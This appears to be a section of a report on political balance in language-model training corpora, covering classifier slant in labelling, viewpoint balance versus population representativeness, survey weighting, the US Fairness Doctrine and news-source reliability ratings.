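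This method has two drawbacks as a test of neutrality. Support for the court's decisions does not measure left-right position, because some decisions please liberals and others please conservatives. Averaging the scores also hides division, because a hundred documents that all score 3 have the same average as fifty that strongly oppose the decisions and fifty that strongly support them.

### Whether classifiers have a slant of their own

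Nearly all of these methods use a language model to classify text, and people run the audits partly because they suspect language models of political bias. The evidence suggests that these classifiers are slanted, but not all in the same direction.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and asked four models whether each was positive, negative or neutral. They presented each statement without a party name and with each of four party names. Attributing a statement to the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and attributing it to the far-right FPÖ made one 15.9 points less likely. Human coders in an earlier experiment also reacted to these two names, but the models responded to the centre-left and centre-right parties as well. Using the party name is somewhat reasonable,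 since the promise of a "modern and objective immigration policy" probably means different things from different parties. But it means that a classifier may label a web page partly by the name at the top rather than by its text alone.

Other errors make strong opinions look more moderate than they are. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave three small models 280 tweets, of which human annotators had labelled 67.5% as opposing abortion. The models labelled only 27.9% to 43.9% that way and labelled too many tweets as taking no side. An auditor who relied on them would have missed much of the conservative text. In Ceron and colleagues' news articles, however, the text that classifiers mistook for neutral was mostly left-leaning. One possible explanation comes from *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which found that models' default answers put them on the libertarian left, and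 that their answers changed little when they were asked to answer as a centrist. A model that treats its own position as the centre might label mildly left-leaning text as neutral. But Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often made the opposite error, labelling neutral news as left-leaning.

Kotte also shows that a correct total can hide bad labels. One model estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, exactly the true figure, while missing 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagging 23.9% of the others. The two errors happened to cancel out, but they would not have in a corpus with a different proportion of hateful tweets.

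Using several models offers limited protection against biased labels. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, combined four models with five prompts to label 2,459 replies to YouTube videos. On the harder replies, the 20 combinations agreed with one another more than with the human coders, so a majority vote would preserve their shared mistakes. Choosing the combination with the best F1 score did not reduce the bias either. For some concepts, including whether a comment was conservative, a higher F1 score was associated with more bias. Ceron and colleagues chose prompts by F1 and combined two models, which is sensible for accuracy but offers little protection against a slant that both models share.

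### Labelling the corpus itself by hand

The best remedy is to have people label documents from the corpus under audit, preferably people from opposing political camps. This is affordable, since Ceron and colleagues paid an outside annotator €330 (22 hours at €15 an hour) to label 200 documents on eight issues. Stolwijk and colleagues mention two statistical methods that correct for the machine's bias by combining a small set of human labels with a large set of machine labels, though they say these methods work only for small to medium-sized samples.

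Human labels alone would not give a precise ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. A random sample of 2,000 documents from Dolma 3 would contain about 120 slanted ones. If 77 of these leaned left and 43 leaned right, the ratio would be 1.8, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Checking documents that the classifier has already labelled left or right is more efficient, because a few hundred of each would give a good estimate of its precision on this corpus. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed documents are among the 94% that the classifier called neutral. If one in a hundred of those were slanted, people would have to read 2,000 of them to find 20, which is too few to tell which side the classifier misses more often.

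## Giving opposing views equal weight

Viewpoint balance requires left-wing and right-wing text to have equal weight in training on every issue in a stated list. A document's weight is its size multiplied by the number of times the model trains on it.

Equal weighting requires no opinion polls or ratings of sources, and people might well agree to it if they didn't know which side had less text. But it favours the smaller side. If one side of a dispute has a tenth of the writers, each of them gets nine times the weight of a writer on the other side.

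### Documents, tokens, authors or arguments

The verdict on the example corpus depends on how the curator measures size. Suppose its left-leaning documents average 800 tokens and its right-leaning ones 1,200, and that the authors and arguments divide as follows:

| Unit (invented figures) | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 36,000 | 24,000 | 1.5 |
| Tokens | 28.8 million | 28.8 million | 1.0 |
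| Authors | 9,000 | 12,000 | 0.75 |
| Distinct arguments | 500 | 250 | 2.0 |

Opposing views can be balanced by number of tokens, authors or distinct arguments. Counting tokens matches how a model learns, but it lets one long book outweigh a hundred columns. Counting authors stops a few prolific bloggers from representing a whole side, but it is rarely practical. As Kandpal and Raffel (2025) point out in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, most webpages have no machine-readable record of who wrote them. Counting distinct arguments comes closest to what people mean by a fair hearing, but it is the hardest to do, since "taxes discourage work" and "taxes discourage saving" could be one argument or two.

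### Ways to even up a corpus, and their costs

The easiest method is to delete text from the side with more of it. Ceron and colleagues classified a sample of Dolma 3 and found 7,936 more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Deleting that many left-leaning documents would remove 28% of the slanted documents but only 1.7% of the sample. The model would lose little general knowledge, but it might lose political arguments that appear in only a few documents.

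Repeating text from the smaller camp avoids discarding any text, but the model learns less from each further pass. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated text with fresh text in small models. When they repeated the whole corpus, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts), and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. They also tried drawing half of the training text from a repeated subset, which is closer to what a curator would do. Using the subset twice did almost no harm, but using it eight times made predictions worse at every model size. Copies did far less harm when spread through training than when placed in a row.

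Higher repetition counts can damage a model. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, devoted 10% of training to repeated documents. In their largest model, with 344 million parameters, repeating each document somewhat more than a hundred times did the most damage. The model was then no better than one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power. The most damaging count fell as models grew, and extending the fitted curve to 7 billion parameters puts it at about eight. That is a long extrapolation, and they warn against treating the curve as exact for very large models. Right-leaning text also makes up well under 10% of the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, so repeating it would probably do less damage overall. Neither experiment tested how well a model learns a political view from repeated text. Repetition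 also can't balance a corpus by number of authors or arguments, because it adds no new ones.

Paying people to write the missing text does add authors. Kandpal and Raffel price a 2,000-word blog post at $4, assuming the writer earns $3.85 an hour and types without stopping to think. They meant this as an underestimate, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost about 400 times what their method predicts. Filling the example corpus's gap of 12,000 documents would cost $48,000 at $4 each, or about $19 million at 400 times that rate. In a corpus with Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents and Dolma 3's proportions, the gap would be about 53 million documents, and filling it would cost more than $200 million even at $4 each.

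A language model can write the text for much less. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style text that a model had composed from scratch did worse than those trained only on web text. Rephrasing a scarce document changes its wording but should preserve its argument, so this method doesn't add arguments either.

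Asking a model for new arguments may add the model's own slant to the corpus. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had nine models write 56,700 news articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. The models tuned to follow instructions showed consistent political bias. A curator who asks such a model for the conservative case against abortion may get a liberal's idea of that case. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) argues that synthetic text needs some signal from outside the model, such as human rewrites, to keep later models from deteriorating. The proof that this works assumes that some of the outside answers are correct, but in a dispute about values there is no agreement on what "correct" means. The best substitute for a correct answer may be to have people who hold the view check the text.

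### One multiplier, or one for each issue

Counting every right-leaning document in the example corpus 1.5 times brings both sides to 36,000 documents. But right-leaning documents on the economy already outnumbered left-leaning ones, and the multiplier widens that gap.

| Left-to-right ratio | Economy | Social questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 12,000 / 16,000 = 0.75 | 24,000 / 8,000 = 3.0 | 36,000 / 24,000 = 1.5 |
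| Right-leaning documents × 1.5 | 12,000 / 24,000 = 0.5 | 24,000 / 12,000 = 2.0 | 36,000 / 36,000 = 1.0 |
| Each issue balanced separately | 16,000 / 16,000 = 1.0 | 24,000 / 24,000 = 1.0 | 40,000 / 40,000 = 1.0 |

To balance each issue separately, the curator uses all 8,000 right-leaning social documents three times and 4,000 of the left-leaning economic ones twice. The counts are then equal, but the model may not learn equally from both sides. If each repeat is worth 0.8 of a new document, which is plausible given Chai and Xiong's results, the right-leaning social documents are equivalent to 20,800 new ones, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning social material is still 1.15.

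A single multiplier would have the same side effect in a real corpus. RefinedWeb's overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 2.27. If a curator counted the right-leaning documents on every issue 2.27 times, the ratio on environmental protection would fall from 3.9 to 1.7. Migration and law and order, which had been fairly even at 1.2 and 1.3, would fall to 0.53 and 0.57, giving right-leaning documents nearly twice the weight of left-leaning ones.

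Separate multipliers for each issue conflict when a document covers several issues. An essay against both immigration and climate policy would need a weight of 3.9 to balance the environment and 1.2 to balance migration. In some corpora, balancing both issues requires removing every document with a particular combination of views. Suppose every document takes a side on both issues, and none is right-leaning on the environment but left-leaning on migration. Let *a* be the total weight of documents on the right on both issues, *b* the total weight of those that favour climate policy but oppose immigration, and *c* the total weight of those on the left on both. Balance on the environment requires *a* = *b* + *c*, and balance on migration requires *a* + *b* = *c*. Both can hold only if *b* is zero, so the curator would have to remove every document that favours climate policy but opposes immigration.

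Text also runs short as the list of issues grows. Suppose the social documents cover ten issues, each with 2,400 left-leaning documents, but only 150 right-leaning documents are about prisons. Balancing that issue by repetition alone would require using each of the 150 documents 16 times, well beyond the four to seven uses that Ettinger and colleagues allow. With a limit of four, they count as 600, so the curator has to delete 1,800 left-leaning documents. Balancing combinations of views as well makes the groups smaller still. Twenty issues form 190 pairs, each with four combinations of left and right views, which makes 760 groups to fill. If each of the 60,000 documents belonged to just one group, the average group would have about 79.

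### False balance

Giving opposing views equal weight is hard to defend when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. Media critics call this false balance, and their standard example is coverage of climate change, where about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

Experiments show that false balance misleads readers. In a study by Koehler, described in Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, everyone saw the same count of experts on each side of an issue, and some people also read comments from experts. Those who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe that the experts agreed. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp (2022), reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside it, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. The effect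 disappeared when people then read a statement about the weight of the evidence.

Repetition may add to the problem. Nieman Lab describes research in which people found claims truer when they were repeated, and this held for climate-sceptic claims even among people who accepted the scientific consensus. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports a panel experiment, with 2,898 Americans in its final wave, in which the benefits of accurate science coverage faded with time and with exposure to sceptical opinion pieces.

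All these experiments tested people who had read a few texts, so they can't show what a balanced corpus does to a model, but they suggest what could happen to users if a model reproduced the balance. Some RefinedWeb documents that oppose stronger environmental protection may deny that the climate is warming, and a curator who balanced the issue by repetition would include each of those documents about four times.

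### Separating facts from values

A defender of viewpoint balance can reply that it applies only to disputes about values. The corpus should follow the evidence on whether humans are warming the planet, but give equal weight to both sides on whether to tax petrol. This works for single questions, but a curator usually keeps or drops whole documents, and many documents mix facts with values.

An imaginary newspaper column against a carbon tax might claim that the climate isn't warming, that the tax would cost a typical family $900 a year, and that governments shouldn't steer how people live. The first claim is false, the second is a forecast that economists might dispute, and the third is about values. A curator who deletes the column to remove the false claim also removes the argument about values, but cutting only the false sentence leaves the corpus with an altered version that the columnist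 didn't write.

Ceron and colleagues say that human experts struggle to distinguish political from non-political text consistently, because a slight change can turn a plain description of a country's taxes into a text about the tax system's inefficiencies.

Still, a curator can filter for facts first and balance afterwards. Suppose 1,000 columns support the carbon tax and 1,000 oppose it, and that 100 of the supporting columns and 400 of the opposing ones rely on a plainly false claim. Removing those leaves 900 supporting and 600 opposing, and giving each opposing column a weight of 1.5 restores equality. This works if people can agree on which claims are plainly false. They often can agree on whether the planet is warming, but not on whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, where the evidence is mixed. Equal weight may be sensible there too, but because the facts are uncertain rather than because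 values differ.

### The Fairness Doctrine

The United States had a balance rule for radio and television from 1949 to 1987. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a chance to be heard. A station had to identify the opposing views and who could best present them, and it had to give them free airtime if no sponsor would pay.

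The fairness doctrine was a much looser standard than viewpoint balance. The FCC asked whether a station had acted reasonably and in good faith, and it protected only views held by "responsible elements". Equal time was a separate rule for election candidates. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, on the grounds that radio frequencies were scarce and most people who wanted to broadcast could not.

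When the FCC found a violation, it usually ordered the station to give the neglected side more airtime. It could also refuse to renew a station's licence, as it did with Brandywine Main-Line Radio in 1970, partly for breaking the doctrine. Even stations that had done nothing wrong could face large legal bills. According to the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985), a television station in Spokane spent 20 months and at least $20,000 in legal costs defeating a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending a documentary on private pensions, in a case the FCC eventually dismissed as moot.

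The FCC rarely punished stations for ignoring an issue, so a station could reduce its risk by avoiding controversy. One radio station in Southern California cancelled a series on religious cults because of the likely cost of a complaint. A curator could likewise achieve balance by leaving an issue out, since a corpus with no text about abortion is balanced on abortion. A definition of viewpoint balance therefore needs to set a minimum amount of text on each issue as well as a ratio between views.

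In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues, but it kept the rule so that Congress could consider the evidence. The next year, a court held that Congress had never made the doctrine law. In 1987 the FCC declared the doctrine unconstitutional and stopped enforcing it. An appeals court upheld the FCC's decision but did not rule on whether the doctrine was constitutional.

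Whether the doctrine reduced coverage is still disputed. In 1974 the FCC had seen no credible evidence that it did. Much of the evidence in the 1985 report came from broadcasters, who had an interest in ending the rule. In one industry survey, only 45% of stations had aired an editorial in the previous two years, but that figure doesn't show how many would have aired one without the doctrine. Supporters replied that the FCC asked stations to answer only a small share of complaints. They could also point to views the doctrine had put on air. In one ballot campaign, an anti-nuclear group used it to get free advertisements on every station that had carried the industry's paid ones.

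The FCC cited the same campaign as an example of pressure on broadcasters, and politicians could apply pressure too. *Back to Muzak?* (Gattuso, 2007) quotes Bill Ruder, a Kennedy administration official, describing a strategy of using the doctrine to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. The rule's wording favoured neither party, but people could still choose which stations to complain about.

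## Matching the views of a population

Population representativeness requires the political text in a corpus to have the same distribution of views as a stated population. In the example country, 38% of adults lean left, 42% lean right and 20% lean neither way. Matching the adults who take a side means aiming for a left-to-right ratio of 38/42, or about 0.90, rather than the 1.0 that equal weight for opposing views would require. A view that a tenth of people hold gets a tenth of the text, so small groups lose the advantage that equal weight gives them.

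### Which people, at what date, and what to count

A curator must first choose which population to match, and even American surveys differ on whom to include. The American National Election Studies cover citizens, while Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is meant to represent all adults in the country (*The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). Both leave out prisoners. A company might prefer to match its own users, and the builder of an English-language corpus might prefer to match English speakers worldwide, including many Indians. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) ask whose views a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT should match, and leave the question open.

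The survey's date matters because a survey measures opinions at one moment, while a corpus contains decades of text. Matching a 2026 survey may mean giving extra weight to essays from 2012 whose authors have since changed their minds.

The curator must also decide whether to represent people, opinions or texts. Representing people means giving each person's writing the same total weight. Representing opinions means weighting the text for each view by the number of people who hold it, whoever wrote the text. A corpus could instead represent the texts that people read, which would favour popular newspapers over obscure blogs. The example corpus has no information about authors or readers, so its curator can match only opinions.

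### Who writes political text

Most people hardly write about politics, so even a very large crawl would not come close to a sample of the population. In a 2020 survey described in AllSides' *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* (2021), only 9% of American social media users said they often posted about political or social issues. An earlier Pew study, reported by Courthouse News, found that 6% of Twitter users wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics. Since 22% of American adults used Twitter, those writers made up little more than 1% of adults.

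People who write political posts online differ from the people who read them. Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022) analysed a year of tweets from a representative sample of American users. People aged 50 and over were 24% of users but wrote 78% of the political tweets. While 41% of users said a lot of what they saw was political, only 12% said the same of what they posted.

The lean of this active minority can change much faster than the population does. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, combined survey answers about voting with answers about how often people posted. In 2020, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in their share of posts on Twitter. By 2024, when the site had become X, Republicans had a small lead in posts, although users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. The people with the strongest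 feelings for one party and against the other posted the most. Earlier, *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (2012) found that, in a sample of people who had used political hashtags, right-leaning users wrote 54% more political content than left-leaning ones, despite being fewer.

Web corpora consist mostly of websites rather than tweets, so *AboutMe* gives more direct evidence about who writes them. It covers 10.3 million English-language websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. Organisations ran three-quarters of the sites. Of the roughly 2 million individuals who stated a social role, 1.1 million had one in arts, design, entertainment, sports or media. Most of the sites with an identifiable country were American or British.

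Filtering changes this mix further. One set of rules for length, repetition and symbols removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. One English-language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Classifiers that score text quality also tended to give slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. The researchers did not measure political views, so the study shows that web authors are unusual but not which way they lean politically.

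Text published by organisations is a problem for a curator who wants a corpus to represent people. A charity's website has many authors or no particular author, and surveys of adults don't include charities. The curator could count the website's text as the views of the charity's staff, its members or nobody, and each choice would give a different corpus.

### Reweighting the example corpus

Pollsters are used to samples that don't match the population. They correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from groups with too few people in the sample and less weight to the others. A curator can do the same with documents:

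1. Find each side's share of the population. Among the 80% of adults who lean one way, 38/80 = 47.5% lean left and 42/80 = 52.5% lean right.
2. Find each side's share of the corpus, which is 60% left and 40% right.
3. Divide the population share by the corpus share. Each left-leaning document gets a weight of 47.5/60 = 0.79, and each right-leaning one gets 52.5/40 = 1.31.
4. Multiply the documents by their weights. The 36,000 left-leaning documents now count as 28,500 and the 24,000 right-leaning ones as 31,500, a ratio of 0.90.

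As with viewpoint balance, correcting the overall ratio can leave the ratios on individual issues wrong. The correction lowers the left-to-right ratio from 0.75 to 0.45 on the economy and from 3.0 to 1.81 on social questions, and the curator needs surveys on each issue to know whether the new ratios match the population's views.

The calculation also leaves out the 20% of adults who lean neither way. The curator could divide them equally between the sides, which would change the target ratio only from 0.90 to 0.92 (48/52). The curator could instead add 15,000 neutral political documents, so that the corpus is 38% left, 42% right and 20% neutral. But a neutral document is usually an even-handed report, while a person who leans neither way may have strong left-wing views on pensions and strong right-wing views on crime, or no interest in politics. The corpus would represent these people better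 if the curator surveyed them on each issue and matched their answers.

### Adding age, region and religion

Two people with the same political lean can hold quite different views, so pollsters weight by much more than party. Pew Research Center weights its panel by characteristics including age, education, race, region, religion, party and 2024 vote. Each added characteristic makes the weights more unequal and the estimates less precise. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) explains Leslie Kish's formula for this loss of precision. When the weights average 1, the formula adds 1 to their variance. Dividing the sample size by the result gives the effective sample size, which is the size of an unweighted sample that would be equally precise.

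The next table applies the formula to the example corpus, on the assumption that the four characteristics are unrelated to one another. A document's weight is therefore the product of four separate weights.

| Characteristic added (invented figures) | Share of adults | Share of documents | Lowest and highest weight | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 52.5% | 40% | 0.79 to 1.31 | 56,300 |
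| Aged over 50 | 45% | 25% | 0.58 to 2.4 | 46,400 |
| Outside big cities | 60% | 30% | 0.33 to 4.7 | 32,500 |
| Attends worship weekly | 30% | 10% | 0.26 to 14.2 | 22,500 |

Matching political lean alone reduces the effective size of the corpus very little, but matching all four characteristics reduces 60,000 documents to the equivalent of 22,500. The corpus has only 180 documents by right-leaning, religious people over 50 who live outside big cities, and training would have to use each of them about 14 times. That is at least twice as often as Ettinger and colleagues allow.

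Pew Research Center limits extreme weights by trimming them at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The same trimming would cap the highest weight in the example corpus at about 5.8, leaving those 180 documents with only about two-fifths of their proper share. The people who appear least often in the corpus would remain the worst represented even after weighting.

Effective size is only a rough guide to how much is lost by weighting a training corpus, because Kish designed the formula for estimating averages. The formula can mislead even for averages. In a sample of hospitals that Zipf and Valliant analyse, it implies that the weights reduce an estimate's efficiency by a factor of more than six, but a formula better suited to the data shows that the sampling design improves the estimate.

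A bigger obstacle is that a curator rarely knows who wrote a web page, whereas pollsters can ask respondents their age and religion. *AboutMe* linked 63.2% of its sites to a country and deliberately did not infer race or gender. Weighting a whole web corpus by demographics is therefore impractical for now, though it could work for smaller collections with known authors.

One such collection is the set of labels that paid annotators give to text. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated pools of annotators who did not represent the population and trained models on their labels for offensive language and hate speech. The unrepresentative pools left the models' accuracy about the same but made their probabilities less reliable. The researchers fixed this by copying labels from under-represented groups until each group's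 share of the labels matched its share of the population. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) simulated a related method and found that it did the most harm to small groups in which the outcome being predicted was common, and that overall accuracy did not reveal this harm. Anyone who reweights a corpus should therefore test the resulting model on each group separately.

### Comparing models with opinion surveys

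Researchers have mostly applied this standard to models rather than to corpora. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys into a test called OpinionQA. They compared the probabilities that nine models assigned to each answer with the responses of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

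The score accounts for the order of the answers, and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose them, in that order. A model that always chose "a great deal" would be an average of one step away from people's answers, out of a possible three, so it would score 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models that had only been pretrained were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. But the newest of these, text-davinci-003, was a poor match for everyone. It scored 0.71 for very liberal people and 0.66 for very conservative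 ones, whereas an older model, ada, scored 0.79 and 0.81. It often gave more than 99% probability to a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, on which even Democrats are less unanimous. All nine models poorly represented people who were over 65, widowed or frequent churchgoers.

Telling the models which group to imitate helped a little but did not remove the differences between groups. Later studies have found much the same. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) measured how well five newer models matched different groups' answers. The models averaged 85.1 out of 100 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for those over 65. Supervision raised these scores to 88.4 and 86.0, leaving the gap at 2.4 points.

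Models also tend to make groups look too uniform. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), Qwen2.5 gave the same response more than 96% of the time when the prompt specified a Chinese person with a low income or no college degree, regardless of the other details. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that models produced differing claims for only 15% of politics questions but for all religion questions.

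The method of comparison can affect the result. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that comparing only majority answers can exaggerate differences between groups. If 51% of one group and 49% of another support a policy, their majorities disagree although their opinions are almost identical. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) shows that reading a model's probabilities and asking it to state percentages can point to different answers for the same group and question.

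Training on survey data can bring a model's answers closer to the public's. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that the improvement carried over to new questions on the same subject, and sometimes from one subject to a related one, such as from politics to trust in institutions. But the training could also damage unrelated abilities, including creativity.

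### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching a population is one of three ways a model can be pluralistic, according to Sorensen and colleagues. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model matches a target population by giving each answer as often as that population does.

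Suppose users ask a model whether the state should raise taxes. If 47.5% of people say yes and 52.5% say no, a distributionally pluralistic model says yes to 47.5% of users and no to the rest. Its answers are representative over thousands of conversations, but each user hears only one side. This is useful for simulating a survey but much less useful for giving advice, where most people would probably prefer an Overton pluralistic model.

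Distributional pluralism requires a corpus with particular proportions of each view. The other two kinds mainly require enough good text for each view, so a view held by 2% of the population might need far more than 2% of the political text. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of later work, separates the kind of pluralism from the choice of people whose judgements count, which may be a whole population, a country or a subgroup. A curator who promises a "representative" corpus should state which kind of pluralism and which people they mean.

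Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a builder who wants a distributionally pluralistic model could pretrain it on more text from the target population. Pretraining fits a model's predictions to its corpus, so the model should in principle learn the proportions of views there. They gave models questions from international surveys before and after post-training and measured the distance between the models' answers and people's, with 0 meaning an exact match. After post-training, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 in one version of LLaMA 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma. It rose in every comparison with a national survey.

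Even before post-training, the models' answers were 0.36 to 0.43 away from Americans' answers, while Japanese people's answers were only 0.26 away. Part of this distance may come from small models being bad at multiple-choice questions. Still, the result gives little reason to expect ordinary web text to produce a model that represents a population.

### One person, one vote

The best argument for matching the population's views is democratic. Someone who posts about politics 50 times a day gets one vote in an election, the same as someone who never posts. It is hard to see why the frequent poster should have more influence over a model that both will use. Matching the population also leaves less to the curator's judgement, because the proportions come from the public.

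Outsiders can also check those proportions, at least roughly. Pew Research Center publishes its weighting variables, response rates and margins of error. Its survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026 had a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but its cumulative response rate was 3%. Weighting can correct only for differences that the pollster measures. A small survey may not even show which side should have more text. With a random sample of 1,000 adults, the right's four-point lead in the example country would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

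Public opinion is a bad guide on questions of fact. If 30% of adults believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, a representative corpus would give false text 30% of the weight on that question. Sorensen and colleagues note that a model that matches a population will repeat common views even when they are harmful, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching the public exactly may not be desirable. Limiting the target to questions of value would help, but documents that mix claims of fact and value would still be a problem, as they are for viewpoint balance.

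Minorities can also object that matching the population reduces the weight of their own writing. Suppose members of a small religion are 1% of adults but wrote 3% of the political text. Matching would cut their weight by two-thirds, although nobody has shown that the extra text did any harm. Pollsters can avoid this problem by using different weights for different purposes. Pew Research Center interviews extra Asian Americans so that it can describe them accurately, then weights them down when it estimates the views of the whole country. A single training corpus has to serve both purposes at once, so the weights that make the whole corpus representative leave the model less to learn from about the small group.

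Members of a permanent minority also know that the rule will favour their opponents. They might accept it anyway, as they accept elections, but elections usually come with rights that protect the losers. Guaranteeing each group a minimum amount of text would be a similar protection, though the corpus would no longer match the population exactly.

The target also changes whenever public opinion does. If the next survey of the example country found 44% of adults on the left and 36% on the right, the required ratio would rise from 0.90 to 1.22, and a corpus that had met the standard would now lean too far right. Supporters can reply that a parliament changes after an election for the same reason, but a parliament has a fixed term, whereas companies may keep using a model, or reusing its corpus, for years. Averaging several surveys would make the target steadier, but the number of years to include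 would be another contestable choice.

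## Weighting sources by reliability

Viewpoint balance and population representativeness can both give false claims a large share of a corpus. Weighting sources by reliability is meant to avoid this by favouring sources rated as accurate. Nobody can fact-check billions of documents, so a curator would have to use other organisations' ratings of whole outlets.

### Who rates outlets, and on what criteria

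NewsGuard, a New York company, scores outlets from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether an outlet publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes these criteria and treats outlets scoring below 60 as unreliable. Some criteria concern transparency, so an outlet can lose points without having published anything false.

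Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates factual reporting and political bias separately. Ad Fontes Media also rates both, but starts from individual articles. At least three analysts rate each article, and their self-reported views are balanced between left, right and centre.

Academics have made lists too. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published eight professional fact-checkers' ratings of how much they trusted each of 60 websites. Jana Lasser and colleagues later combined other people's lists of problematic sites into ratings for 4,767 sites.

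### How far the ratings agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared these five sets of ratings and the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 low-credibility sites. They rescaled each set to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, so raters largely agree on which outlets are better than others. Some of that agreement is built in, though, because the Iffy index takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check, which relies on fact-checkers from the same international network as Pennycook and Rand's eight.

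| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Eight fact-checkers | Lasser's list | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

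Common Dreams and Raw Story are on the left, and Fox News and Breitbart are on the right. Raters agree closely about the *New York Times*, but their scores for Common Dreams range from 0.03 to 0.75.

Raters who rank outlets in the same order can still disagree about which ones pass a given cut-off. In this data, NewsGuard scored Fox News at 0.57. A cut-off of 0.60 would remove Fox News under the NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check ratings but keep it under those of Ad Fontes. Lin and colleagues warn that the scales are not equivalent, and that a threshold designed for one will mark different outlets as unreliable when applied to another.

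The combined score in the last column was calculated with a statistical method that fills in missing ratings and extracts what the rating sets have in common. It covers 11,520 websites and accounts for 68% of the variation in the ratings. But the researchers included ratings of political bias as well as accuracy, so an accurate magazine with strong opinions will probably score lower than an equally accurate news agency. A curator who uses the score would therefore penalise partisanship as well as error.

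### Ratings and political lean

Right-leaning outlets in the United States tend to get lower ratings than left-leaning ones. On the combined scale, Infowars scores 0.05, the Gateway Pundit 0.11 and Newsmax 0.29, while Daily Kos, one of the lowest-rated left-leaning sites, scores 0.41. The gap between the cable channels MSNBC (0.59) and Fox News (0.53) is much smaller. However, NewsGuard says in its *Petition to Quash* (2026) that it rates Fox News above MSNBC.

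In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites on seven social media platforms. They measured quality with the combined score and political lean with GPT-4o. The further right a platform's average link was, the lower its average quality, with a correlation of −0.93. That figure compares seven platform averages, and averages usually correlate more strongly than the individual items behind them. The researchers also describe the correlation across outlets as strong, but it is probably weaker than −0.93.

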